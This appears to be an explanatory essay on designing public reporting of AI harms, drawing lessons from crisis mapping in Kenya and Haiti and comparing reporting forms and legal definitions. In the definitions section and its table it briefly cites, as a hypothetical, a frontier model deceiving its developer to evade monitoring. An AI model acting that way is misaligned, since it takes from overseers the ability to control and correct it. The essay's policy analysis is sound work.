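# Designing public incident reporting for deployed AI systems: what crisis mapping teaches

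## Public reports of AI harm and the experience of crisis mapping

Public incident reporting for artificial intelligence collects accounts from users, bystanders and others who have seen an AI system cause harm, or come close to it, in ordinary use. The practice is young. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018 (AI Incident Database, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

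Crisis mapping is ten years older than public reporting of AI harm. It means gathering reports from the public and other sources during a disaster, a conflict or an election and placing them on a map, so that responders or the public can see what is happening where. It began in Kenya in January 2008 and had its first very large test in Haiti two years later. The people who ran those projects soon faced the same difficulties that AI reporting faces now. Messages came in faster than anyone could read them, many described the same event, some were false, and the organisations able to help did not always act.

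### What tests and monitors miss

Before releasing an AI system, developers run evaluations and hire red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make the system misbehave. These tests can only cover failures that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that they miss behaviour that emerges only in use, attacks nobody tried in the laboratory, and uses nobody foresaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, adds that developers do worst when a system is used in a setting they did not anticipate.

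Automated monitors can detect problems in a running system that leave a measurable trace, such as a failed request, a slow response or an output that trips a content filter, but many harms leave no such trace. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the case of an Australian patient who had agreed to let AI software transcribe a medical appointment. The software reportedly added a false claim about taking psychedelic mushrooms to the patient's record. A monitor counting failed requests would have missed this error, which took someone who knew the patient's history to spot.

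*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people, rather than automated monitors, reported incidents at Microsoft. It used records from the company's internal incident system for June 2020 to February 2024, comparing hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, which run models such as GPT-4 for customers, with an equal number in Microsoft's other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Part of the gap reflects the immaturity of the generative AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of their monitors from older kinds of service. The generative AI services had less varied monitoring too, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-detected incidents, compared with about 74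 for the other services.

The 38.3% figure covers faults in a service, not harms to the public, and the "people" it refers to include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Among the severe cases that the researchers studied closely, about half were slowdowns or outages and another third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, meaning poor or nonsensical answers and malfunctioning content filters, and users often detected the incidents in this group. The study therefore does not give the share of AI harm that only the public can find, which nobody has measured. That share could well be higher than 38.3%, because a company can measure its own response times, while harm to a patient happens where the company cannot see it. Sidhu and colleagues, who cite the figure, think that some harms with diffuse effects will be discovered only if the people affected report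 them.

Chen and colleagues also found that human reports are harder to use. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of the incidents that monitors raised, and took longer to resolve the human-reported incidents. This is because a monitor's ticket names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide, while a person describes the problem as it appears from outside the system. However, only 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors.

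### Report, incident, near miss, hazard, flaw

A *report* is a single submission by a person or organisation describing something that happened or that the reporter saw. An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred, and many reports may describe the same incident. A *near miss* is an incident in which harm was about to occur but something stopped it. A *flaw* is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. *Hazard* is a looser term from safety engineering for any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

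In the medical case, the software's tendency to invent statements is a flaw, and the false entry in the record is an incident. If the patient and the clinic each complained, there would be two reports of one incident. If the doctor had spotted the false sentence and deleted it in time, the event would have been a near miss.

Bodies that collect or regulate incidents make these distinctions differently. The founders of the AI Incident Database chose the word "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intended harm, and "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not name events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The practical test is whether the harm would probably have happened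 in much the same way without the system. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. The database classes dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues". One example is the news that small alterations to a street sign can fool machine learning systems, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. A "report" in this database is a source document, often a news article or court filing, so its total of 6,173 reports is not a count of witnesses.

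The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "incident" only for harm that has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, list four kinds: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They interpret these broadly, counting psychological harm as injury to health and damage to a person's reputation as a violation of rights. They classify near misses as hazards.

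Legislators have defined incidents more narrowly still. The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concerns only frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, and defines a "critical safety incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, three of the four kinds require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control that causes death or injury. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed some categories to events that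 result in harm. The fourth kind does not require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Four cases show how far apart the definitions fall, supposing that each happened where the law in question applies.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
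|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software writes a false drug claim into a patient's record | Incident | Incident, if it hurt the patient's reputation or mental health | Only if it seriously harmed health or breached a fundamental-rights duty | No |
| A bank employee stops a transfer that a cloned voice had talked a customer into | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No | No |
| Researchers show that an altered street sign fools an image classifier | Issue | Hazard | No | No |
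| A frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, raising catastrophic risk, and nobody is hurt | Issue, unless harm nearly followed | Hazard | No | Yes |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses. The bank employee's intervention is counted as an incident in one collection and a hazard in another, so totals from the two cannot be compared directly. The disagreement also burdens reporters, who know that something went wrong but have no reason to know which legal or editorial category it belongs to.

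People can report problems with AI systems through three main kinds of channel. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run forms and inboxes for problems with their own systems. Incident databases take cases involving any developer's system, mostly from public submissions, but the OECD's monitor still draws on news articles while an open submission process is in development, as described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Regulators have also begun to open channels. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), for example, accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public and developers through a portal described on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

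### Kenya, January 2008

Crisis mapping started in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, when violence broke out across the country. The government banned live broadcasts, and much of the mainstream press censored itself. Ory Okolloh, a Kenyan blogger, asked readers to comment or email with what they were witnessing, but could not keep up with the replies. In *Ushahidi, or 'testimony'*, Okolloh recalls that this led to the idea of a dedicated website where people could report violence anonymously, by web or text message, and see the reports on a map.

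Okolloh posted the idea on 3 January 2008. Volunteers came together within a day or two, and the site went live less than a week after that. Some 15 to 20 developers contributed, and the project had no funding. They called it Ushahidi, Swahili for "testimony". More than 250 people used it to share information, and some radio stations used it as a source. Staff typed in the text messages by hand and approved every report before it appeared, a process Okolloh calls "rather ad hoc". Okolloh judged that some information was better than none, so accuracy was not the first aim. Okolloh also wanted the site to be a memorial, so that Kenyans would remember how bad things had been.

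Okolloh hoped that this first map would help people work out where help was most needed, but she describes no agency that had committed to act on it. Nor did having the software ensure that people would report. When the team set up a site for the war in eastern Congo that November, they received far fewer reports than they had expected.

### One text message in Haiti

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 killed more than 230,000 people in Haiti and knocked out the country's emergency line. Most of the mobile network still stood or could be repaired quickly, and text messages got through when calls did not. Within 48 hours of first discussing the idea, a loose group of technologists, aid workers and volunteers had opened 4636, a free number that anyone in Haiti could text, and the project became Mission 4636.

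One sender wrote that Diquini, a badly hit area near Carrefour, had received no aid. The relief agencies were based at the airport, on the other side of Port-au-Prince, and the road to Diquini was poor.

A message like this was free to send, and radio stations had publicised the number. An automatic reply said only "message received" in Kreyòl, French and English. The organisers chose words that look alike in the three languages, without promising anything. The sender's message then appeared in a web form for a volunteer who read Haitian Kreyòl and could be anywhere in the world. The volunteer translated it into English, chose a category from a list based on United Nations categories, and marked the location on a map.

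Placing each message on the map was the difficult step because text messages did not include the sender's location and many Haitian place names were missing from online maps. Volunteers helped one another in a chat room beside the form. *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* (Meier and Munro, 2010) reproduces an exchange in which one volunteer asks where Thomassin is and another replies with coordinates, noting that Google's map shows no street names there. Meier and Munro count more than 200 such exchanges in the first two weeks.

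The finished record, in English with a category and coordinates, went to responders, mainly the US military, through a restricted data feed. Two other messages from the Diquini area, sent from different phones, arrived around the same time. The World Food Programme made the delivery and found about 2,500 people there.

Mission 4636 processed 80,000 messages in this way and turned them into 45,000 relevant, unique reports. Around 2,000 volunteers, most of them from the Haitian diaspora, did the early work, and paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over from the sixth week. The median time between a message's arrival and its appearance in the responders' feed was under five minutes. Meier and Munro had earlier reported an average of ten minutes. The figures can both be right, since a few long delays raise an average but barely change a median. Both measure how quickly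 people turned a text into a record, not how quickly help arrived. Because the organisers did not know how many requests the responders could meet, they never advertised 4636 as an emergency service.

The "Haiti crisis map" was a separate and much smaller operation, though popular accounts often use the name for all of this work. On the evening of the earthquake, Patrick Meier and David Kobia of Ushahidi, by then an organisation as well as a piece of software, set up a public map, and students at Tufts University in Boston ran it. The students gathered reports from social media, news, radio and email. From 19 January they also took in messages that Mission 4636 had already translated. They refined the coordinates of these messages and published some of them. About 5% of Mission 4636's messages reached the map, and the students took a median of more than four hours to place a message.

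The map's importance is disputed. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* credits it with helping responders target resources quickly and effectively, but its two authors were students at the Tufts school where the map was made. Meier, who had launched the map, and Munro, who coordinated the translation, write that the US Marine Corps acted on information from the Boston team. That seems likely enough for particular cases, but most of the messages went to responders through the direct feed, and the speed and volume figures are for Mission 4636, not the map.

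### From earthquakes to AI systems

Much of the work of handling a report is the same in AI incident reporting and crisis mapping. A stranger writes a few lines in their own words, and a usually understaffed team has to work out what the lines mean, whether they concern an event already on file, whether they are true and who should see them. Experience in Haiti suggests that people who know the setting do this best. A nurse may well be as useful in reading a complaint about medical software as a Haitian was in finding Thomassin.

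AI incident reports differ from crisis reports first in what they must identify. In Haiti, a report was of little use to a helicopter crew without a location, while an AI report needs to identify a system and its version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, because laws differ between places. A reporter may be unable to supply this information. For example, a patient whose clinic uses transcription software has probably never heard of the model it runs on.

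Disaster reports also go stale. A request for water lapses when a truck arrives or the family moves on, which is why minutes mattered to Mission 4636. The behaviour behind an AI report can persist until somebody changes the system, and can recur wherever that version runs. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced the "variant", a repeat incident with the same system and similar causes and harms, because some machine learning systems produce many incidents. Some flaws affect several developers' models. The tenth report of the same behaviour may therefore be worth more than the first, because it shows that the behaviour is not a one-off, and a report that arrives a month late may still be useful. Speed matters less than it did in Haiti, unless the harm is spreading or severe, and the ability to connect reports from distant places matters more.

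The hardest difference is that the party able to repair harm from an AI system is often the developer or deployer whom the report accuses. That party holds the logs, may be the only one who can change the system, and stands to lose customers or a lawsuit if the report is true. The US Coast Guard, by contrast, was not responsible for the earthquake and lost nothing by believing a text message about it.

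Kenya is a closer precedent here than Haiti. The Kenyan government wanted to review media reports before they went out, and Okolloh quotes an online article expressing suspicion that official accounts understated the damage. Ushahidi let people report without going through a party that had a stake in what was reported, but it could not send anyone to help. AI reporting is divided in the same way. Independent databases can publish a case but cannot change the model, and the developers who can change it have reasons to keep the case quiet.

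## Collecting reports: channels, forms and the people who stay silent

A reporting channel's phone number, language and questions largely determine which reports it receives. Mission 4636 in Haiti is a useful first example because so many people used it.

### How Haitians came to text 4636

Haitians first heard of 4636 on the radio. *Media, Information Systems and Communities* (Nelson, Sigal and Zambrano, 2011) reports that almost every household had one, while only about half the population could read and the earthquake had stopped the newspapers from printing. The Thomson Reuters Foundation asked Signal FM to tell listeners about the number. The station stayed on the air throughout and had an audience of nearly three million.

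The number was short enough to remember, and Digicel, the largest phone company, let people text it for free. At first, Haitians had no other free way to contact aid agencies from a distance. They could write in Kreyòl, in their own words, without choosing a category or filling in a form. All these conditions held at once, so we cannot tell from Haiti which mattered most. Phone ownership also limited who could take part, as the country had 3.6 million mobile phones for 9.6 million people.

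The channel soon ran into trouble because two services shared it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation began sending health bulletins from the same number, 4636. Anyone who texted that number was subscribed without being asked and could not unsubscribe. Each bulletin brought hundreds of replies within minutes, and Meier and Munro estimate that these stray replies outnumbered genuine messages by at least ten to one. Nobody had told the volunteers about the bulletins, so they took three days to work out where the replies were coming from.

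People who had asked for water or medical help now received public health advice. One media worker recalled the complaint as "all I get is how to wash my hands". In a telephone survey of 450 subscribers that the foundation supported, more than 97% called the information practical and trustworthy. But Nelson and colleagues report that, for some Haitians, the mix-up "tainted" 4636 as a way to ask for help. An AI company that answers an account of serious harm with a link to its help pages runs a similar risk.

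### An open crowd or an invited one

Anyone in Haiti with a phone could text 4636, an example of open crowdsourcing. In *Why Bounded Crowdsourcing is Important for Crisis Mapping and Beyond* (2011), Patrick Meier, who had helped to launch the Haiti crisis map, describes an alternative for organisers who worry about unreliable reports. In "bounded crowdsourcing", a few trusted people each invite perhaps three others whom they trust fully and can vouch for, and those people do the same. Ten founders would become a network of 130 after two rounds. Meier took the idea from snowball sampling, in which social scientists ask each participant to recommend others.

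Meier concedes that a network of trusted recruits is unlikely to be representative but expects its information to be more trustworthy. In a comment on the post, Rajani Selvadurai objected that people tend to recruit others like themselves, so the organisers may learn a great deal about a "small, visible and well-connected population" and little about the people in most need. Meier replied that the method is meant to recruit people one trusts, and that dispatchers act on emergency calls even though those aren't a representative sample either.

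Both have a point, but for different uses. One trustworthy report of a blocked road is enough to reroute a truck, but an agency deciding which district to help first needs to know which districts it has not heard from. Similarly, a single good report may be enough to fix a flaw in an AI system, but a regulator who wants to know which groups the system harms most would be misled by a network of well-connected reporters.

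Organisers can use both approaches in one project. *Why the muggle doesn't like the term "bounded crowdsourcing"* (2011), a blog post replying to Meier, breaks a crisis map into tasks and suggests deciding how open each should be. It proposes advertising the map to everyone but letting only trusted or accountable people mark reports as verified. Meier told Nieman Lab that Al Jazeera combined the two approaches on one map, which included reports its journalists texted and tweeted as well as contributions from the public.

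AI developers already use something like bounded crowdsourcing. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that only invited researchers can join Anthropic's programme of rewards for finding ways around its models' safeguards. Such a group can be very good at finding flaws that take skill to detect, but it is unlikely to include the patient whose medical record contains an invented sentence. That is a reason to let anyone submit reports and restrict who checks them.

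### Twelve AI reporting systems compared

In Haiti, volunteers turned plain messages into structured records, but most AI reporting systems leave much of that work to the reporter. For their FLARE-AI project, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these systems, using versions of the forms from various dates between July 2025 and January 2026.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
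|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
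| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents in any system | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
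| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 29 | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle reports of security holes for other companies. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps software makers and researchers deal with such holes. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency. MITRE ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. The AIAAIC Repository is a public collection of AI incidents and controversies run by independent researchers. The OECD's framework, which some governments use among themselves, has no public reporting form yet.

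Much of the design of these channels and forms comes from computer security, where the typical reporter is an expert who has found a way to break something. Even experts have trouble using them. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one suited a particular flaw. Google's bounty programme defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts only three.

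A longer form does not always collect more kinds of information. The MITRE ATLAS form has 53 fields and covers 19 kinds, while the OECD form has 29 fields and covers 21. Forms also often omit the model version and access route, which developers need. The name "Claude" alone covers several model families, each with its own versions and modes. Longpre and colleagues report, without giving an exact number, that most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

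### Short forms and useful reports

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about its own reporting form. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The others came from incident databases, security bodies, child-safety and policy organisations and bug-bounty companies. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. The list of participants has no category for ordinary users or people harmed by an AI system, so the team learned more about what specialists find difficult than about what would discourage a patient or a job applicant from reporting.

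The experts disagreed about how long the form should be. Those who file reports wanted few required questions and warned that a complicated form would put people off, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and send it to the right team. Developers asked for a way to identify the session so that they could find the logs. Most reporters cannot supply some of the information that recipients want. For example, the prototype had a section on the cause of the flaw, but academics pointed out that an outsider usually cannot tell whether the cause was the training data or a hidden instruction.

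The resulting form has eight steps, and a reporter's early answers determine which later questions appear. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does the report involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers sort the submission into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, so reporters do not need to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability. Questions about attackers appear only if the reporter has said that misuse is possible. Someone who selects "psychological" harm then sees more specific kinds, such as harassment.

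Next, the reporter identifies the AI system, or answers "unknown", and may leave contact details, which the team originally required. The team also moved the questions about harm ahead of the written description to help people decide what to write. It changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the first wording seemed to make reporters admit their own wrongdoing.

Six fields are compulsory, although an appendix to the paper gives the number as six to eight. They cover the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the effects, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, then download the report or choose organisations to receive it.

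If a reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the form stops the normal process and directs them to specialist authorities. Possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal in many places, so a reporter who attached an image as evidence could commit a crime, and so could the organisation that stored it. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this. Some of the experts had suggested a second track, in which the authorities would receive the evidence and FLARE-AI would take a separate report without the sensitive material. The developer could then learn that its model had a problem without anyone circulating the images. Stopping the report is safer, but the developer may then hear nothing through this channel.

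The team released the form in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). We don't yet know whether it brings in more or better reports. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research, and their evidence so far comes from sessions in which researchers tried the prototypes. A fairly simple trial could test the central idea by giving some visitors a short form and others a long one, then counting both the completed reports and the ones a developer could act on.

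### Who must report, under what name, and about what

A good form does not settle who has to use it or what happens to them afterwards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, draws on nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, to list seven choices that the founders of a system have to make:

- whether it exists to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
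- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

The first choice is whether the system is for learning or for accountability, and it constrains most of the others. A pilot, for example, will describe a mistake more freely to an organisation that cannot punish pilots. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to serve both purposes, and suggested that a government wanting both may need two systems.

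The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies know about failures they would rather not publicise. Wei and Heim cite research that found 10.1% fewer complaints of identity theft on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But companies exploit loose wording in such laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the key was stolen along with the data. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Even when reporting is mandatory, developers can't report harm they don't know about.

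Voluntary systems can collect more kinds of events from more kinds of people. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, normally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, and there are almost no trade unions to help run such a scheme.

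In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report a wider range voluntarily. A company that reported promptly and openly would get some legal protection, unless it had been wilfully negligent. They want to start narrow so that minor or inconsistent reports do not overwhelm a small agency. They acknowledge that scarce resources might then go to more speculative dangers while existing problems such as bias get less attention.

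US road-safety regulators have required makers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within one day. That leaves little time to investigate, so Wei and Heim suggest that companies could send a brief first report of a severe AI incident and add the details later. Much like FLARE-AI's optional fields, this eases the conflict between short forms and full information by asking for the essentials first.

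**Anonymous or named.** According to the studies Wei and Heim review, fear of reprisal or a damaged reputation is one of the main reasons individuals do not report. Removing confidentiality can also change which kinds of incidents people report. But a recipient cannot ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, which makes investigation harder, and one person can more easily pose as many people. In a confidential system, the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from others. This avoids some of the problems of both approaches if reporters trust the recipient.

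Anonymity is harder to arrange when reports go to the AI developer. A session identifier lets an engineer find the faulty conversation, but it may also lead to the user's account, even if the user left the name field blank. People should know this before they supply the identifier. Some will remain afraid whatever the rules are. Studies have found the same fear among users of anonymous systems.

Near misses are far more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses before anyone is hurt. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system limited to serious harm would have excluded most of what staff reported.

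The objection to collecting near misses is that there may be too many reports to handle. Zhu and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI every day. If only one user in 100,000 reported a near miss each day, there would still be thousands of daily reports, many of them perhaps ordinary product complaints. Nobody knows whether near misses are related to serious harm in AI as they are in hospitals. It seems sensible to accept near-miss reports from people who can recognise a real danger, such as a bank employee who stops a fraudulent transfer, and to be more selective about wrong answers that a user spotted at once.

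### Where one complaint gets lost

Gailmard and colleagues mention recent lawsuits alleging that AI systems wrongly denied insurance claims for critical care. Suppose software predicts that a woman will recover from a stroke faster than she actually does, and her insurer relies on that prediction to stop paying for her rehabilitation. The insurer's letter doesn't mention the software, so she assumes a person made the decision. She thinks her problem is with her insurer, and it wouldn't occur to her to look for an AI incident database.

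She may well complain, but probably to the insurer. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider. Only 26% told the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If the insurer treats her complaint as an ordinary appeal, staff may restore the payments and close the file. She then has what she needed, but the developer has not learned that its prediction was wrong, and the next patient may receive the same letter.

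Now suppose she reads about the lawsuits and begins to suspect the software, but does not know who made it. Of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, four take reports only about the operator's own products, and most of the others deal with vulnerabilities, attacks or security incidents. The clearest options left are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The first builds its records from documents such as news articles and court filings, but she has only a letter.

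Even if she finds a suitable form, she may decide not to use it. She still depends on the insurer for her treatment and may not want to annoy it. She may also expect her report to achieve nothing. Some railway companies left the US scheme for the same reason, because they thought it was ineffective.

None of these losses is random. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot knows that a machine wrote it, knows the product's name and can take a screenshot. Someone whom a hidden system has turned down for treatment, a job or a loan may have none of those advantages. Public reports will therefore tend to overrepresent chatbot failures relative to bad decisions by hidden systems. Among the people those systems turn down, the ones with a lawyer, spare time or a journalist's attention are the most likely to appear in the reports. Statistical methods can correct for some of this bias, but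 only with information about the people who did not report. Neither the FLARE-AI survey nor the two papers on institutional design measured how many AI reports disappear at each stage.

High reporting rates are possible when the event is obvious and the channels are familiar. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that US aviation systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed.

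The stroke patient could use both kinds of help. If her insurer had to state in the letter that software had contributed to the decision, and print an address for reporting errors, she would learn about the channel when she needed it, much as Haitians did from the radio. The billing staff at her hospital could also report. They may see dozens of refusals a month, not just hers, and notice that the same insurer has begun to cut off stroke patients after the same number of days.

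## Turning a message into a usable record

One message to 4636 said that a family at a numbered address in Carrefour needed food and water. Responders could not search or sort thousands of such sentences, so volunteers turned each one into a *record*, an entry with separate fields for the kind of need, the place and the time. A complaint about an AI system needs the same work, but its record has to identify the system and the harm that resulted, and the system may matter more than the place.

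Filling in these fields takes judgement. Munro's *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* reproduces a chat in which one volunteer asked whether "akwatab" was short for potable water, and another replied that it was a pill that makes water safe to drink. A wrong guess could have sent responders a request for the wrong supplies, and a responder who read only the English version could not have detected the mistake.

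A mistake at this stage affects every later stage. Staff looking for duplicates compare places and times, whoever sets priorities looks at the category, and analysts count the labels. If the original message stays attached to the record, someone can at least check the record against it. Researchers later did this with the messages from Haiti, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### How well volunteers sorted the Haitian messages

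Camponovo (2013), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Volunteered Geographic Information for Emergency Response*, reread and recategorised messages from the Haiti crisis map. The map's volunteers could give each message up to eight main categories and 42 subcategories. Their main categories were consistent with Camponovo's for 49.88% of the messages, and their subcategories for only 26.59%. Camponovo contrasts this with the estimate of 64% correct in *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011).

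Munro looked instead at Mission 4636's own platform and found that its workers mostly agreed with one another. CrowdFlower, the company that hosted the work from the third week, normally gave each task to several people, but Hester, Shaw and Biewald (2010) explain in *Scalable crisis relief* that the emergency left no time for this. Because most messages went to one person, they thought agreement could not be calculated. Munro noticed that some texts had reached several workers anyway, because people sent the same message twice or the software reissued old messages when the queue was empty. These repeats supplied 9,170 judgements on 1,971 messages. With two problem categories left out, agreement on emergencies was 94%.

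Both findings can be right, because they concern different workers and different messages. The students who ran the map did not speak Kreyòl and handled only a small share of the messages, while Mission 4636's workforce was overwhelmingly Haitian. The repeated messages were not a random sample and may have been easier than most.

The two checks also measured different things. Camponovo compared the volunteers' categories with those assigned by one person, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. Munro, who had helped run the project he was assessing, measured whether workers agreed with each other, but they could all agree and still be wrong.

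Munro left out two categories. The first, "Response", was meant for news that help had arrived, such as a food distribution, but the instructions were unclear and workers more often used it for requests for food. When two workers made this mistake on the same message, they agreed on the wrong label, and a responder who trusted it would have thought that hungry people were being fed. Workers used the second category, "Other", when they were unsure. In Hester and colleagues' figures, "Other" and blank labels together made up over 80% of the total, so the 94% probably describes only the minority of messages that workers could place in a definite category.

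A project after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had a better check on its volunteers' accuracy, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had inspected damage on the ground. More than 6,700 volunteers looked at aerial photographs and rated the damage as little or none, medium, or heavy. In *Aerial Damage Assessment Following Hurricane Sandy*, Chan, Crowley and colleagues (2013) found that a majority chose the same rating for 93.5% of the 17,070 photographs that had at least three ratings. Three people clicking at random would produce a majority 78% of the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Chan and colleagues found no strong correlation between the volunteers' ratings and FEMA's inspections.

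Timing and scale explained part of the mismatch. Flood water visible from the air had sometimes drained before the inspectors arrived, and a photograph covered a wide area in which perhaps only a small part was damaged. But none of the images that FEMA classed as "destroyed" had consistently received high ratings, even from the mapping specialists the project recruited as a check. The form also had no way to skip a blurred or black image, so some specialists said they clicked "heavy" to reach the next one, and others said they clicked "light".

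### From places to model versions

The Kreyòl speakers' median time was under five minutes and the Boston students' was over four hours, but this gap exaggerates the difference in skill because both times include any wait before somebody opened the message. To test accuracy, Munro used about 1,000 messages that other people had later mapped again, with better maps and less time pressure. The two groups were close, with the Kreyòl speakers having a slightly smaller median error and the students a slightly smaller average error, though the difference in average error was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved significantly when the students corrected locations that Kreyòl speakers had already marked. A quick first pass by people who knew the country, followed by a slower check, worked better than either group alone.

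Some messages did not give an exact location. Dillingham (2012), in *Visual Analytical Approaches to Evaluate Uncertainty and Bias in Crowdsourced Crisis Information*, gives the example "In Les Cayes", which names a whole town. The map's software could not save a report without a latitude and longitude, so volunteers had to choose a point, and the map showed a more precise location than the sender had given.

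Dillingham discusses a remedy from natural history museums, which have to work out where specimens were collected from old handwritten labels. The "point-radius" method records the most likely point and the farthest the true location could be from it. It works best when the description refers to a place with clear boundaries. Haitian reports often did not, and *Characterising Locality Descriptions in Crowdsourced Crisis Information* found their vagueness and ambiguity a significant challenge.

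AI incident records could use the same idea for model versions. From a complaint about "the chatbot on my bank's website, last Tuesday evening", an engineer could learn how the customer reached the system, but not the model, its version or its settings. If the version is uncertain, the person filling in the record could enter the most likely one and the range of other possibilities, instead of guessing a single version or leaving the field blank.

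It is harder to say who has the local knowledge. A Haitian volunteer could often place a message from memory, but what there is to know about the bank's chatbot is divided among several parties:

- The customer knows what they typed, what came back and roughly when.
- The bank knows who supplied the chatbot and which settings it chose.
- The supplier knows which developer's model the chatbot runs on.
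- The developer knows which version was running that evening.

Sidhu and colleagues similarly note that signs of an incident may lie with cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on a model. They add that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply.

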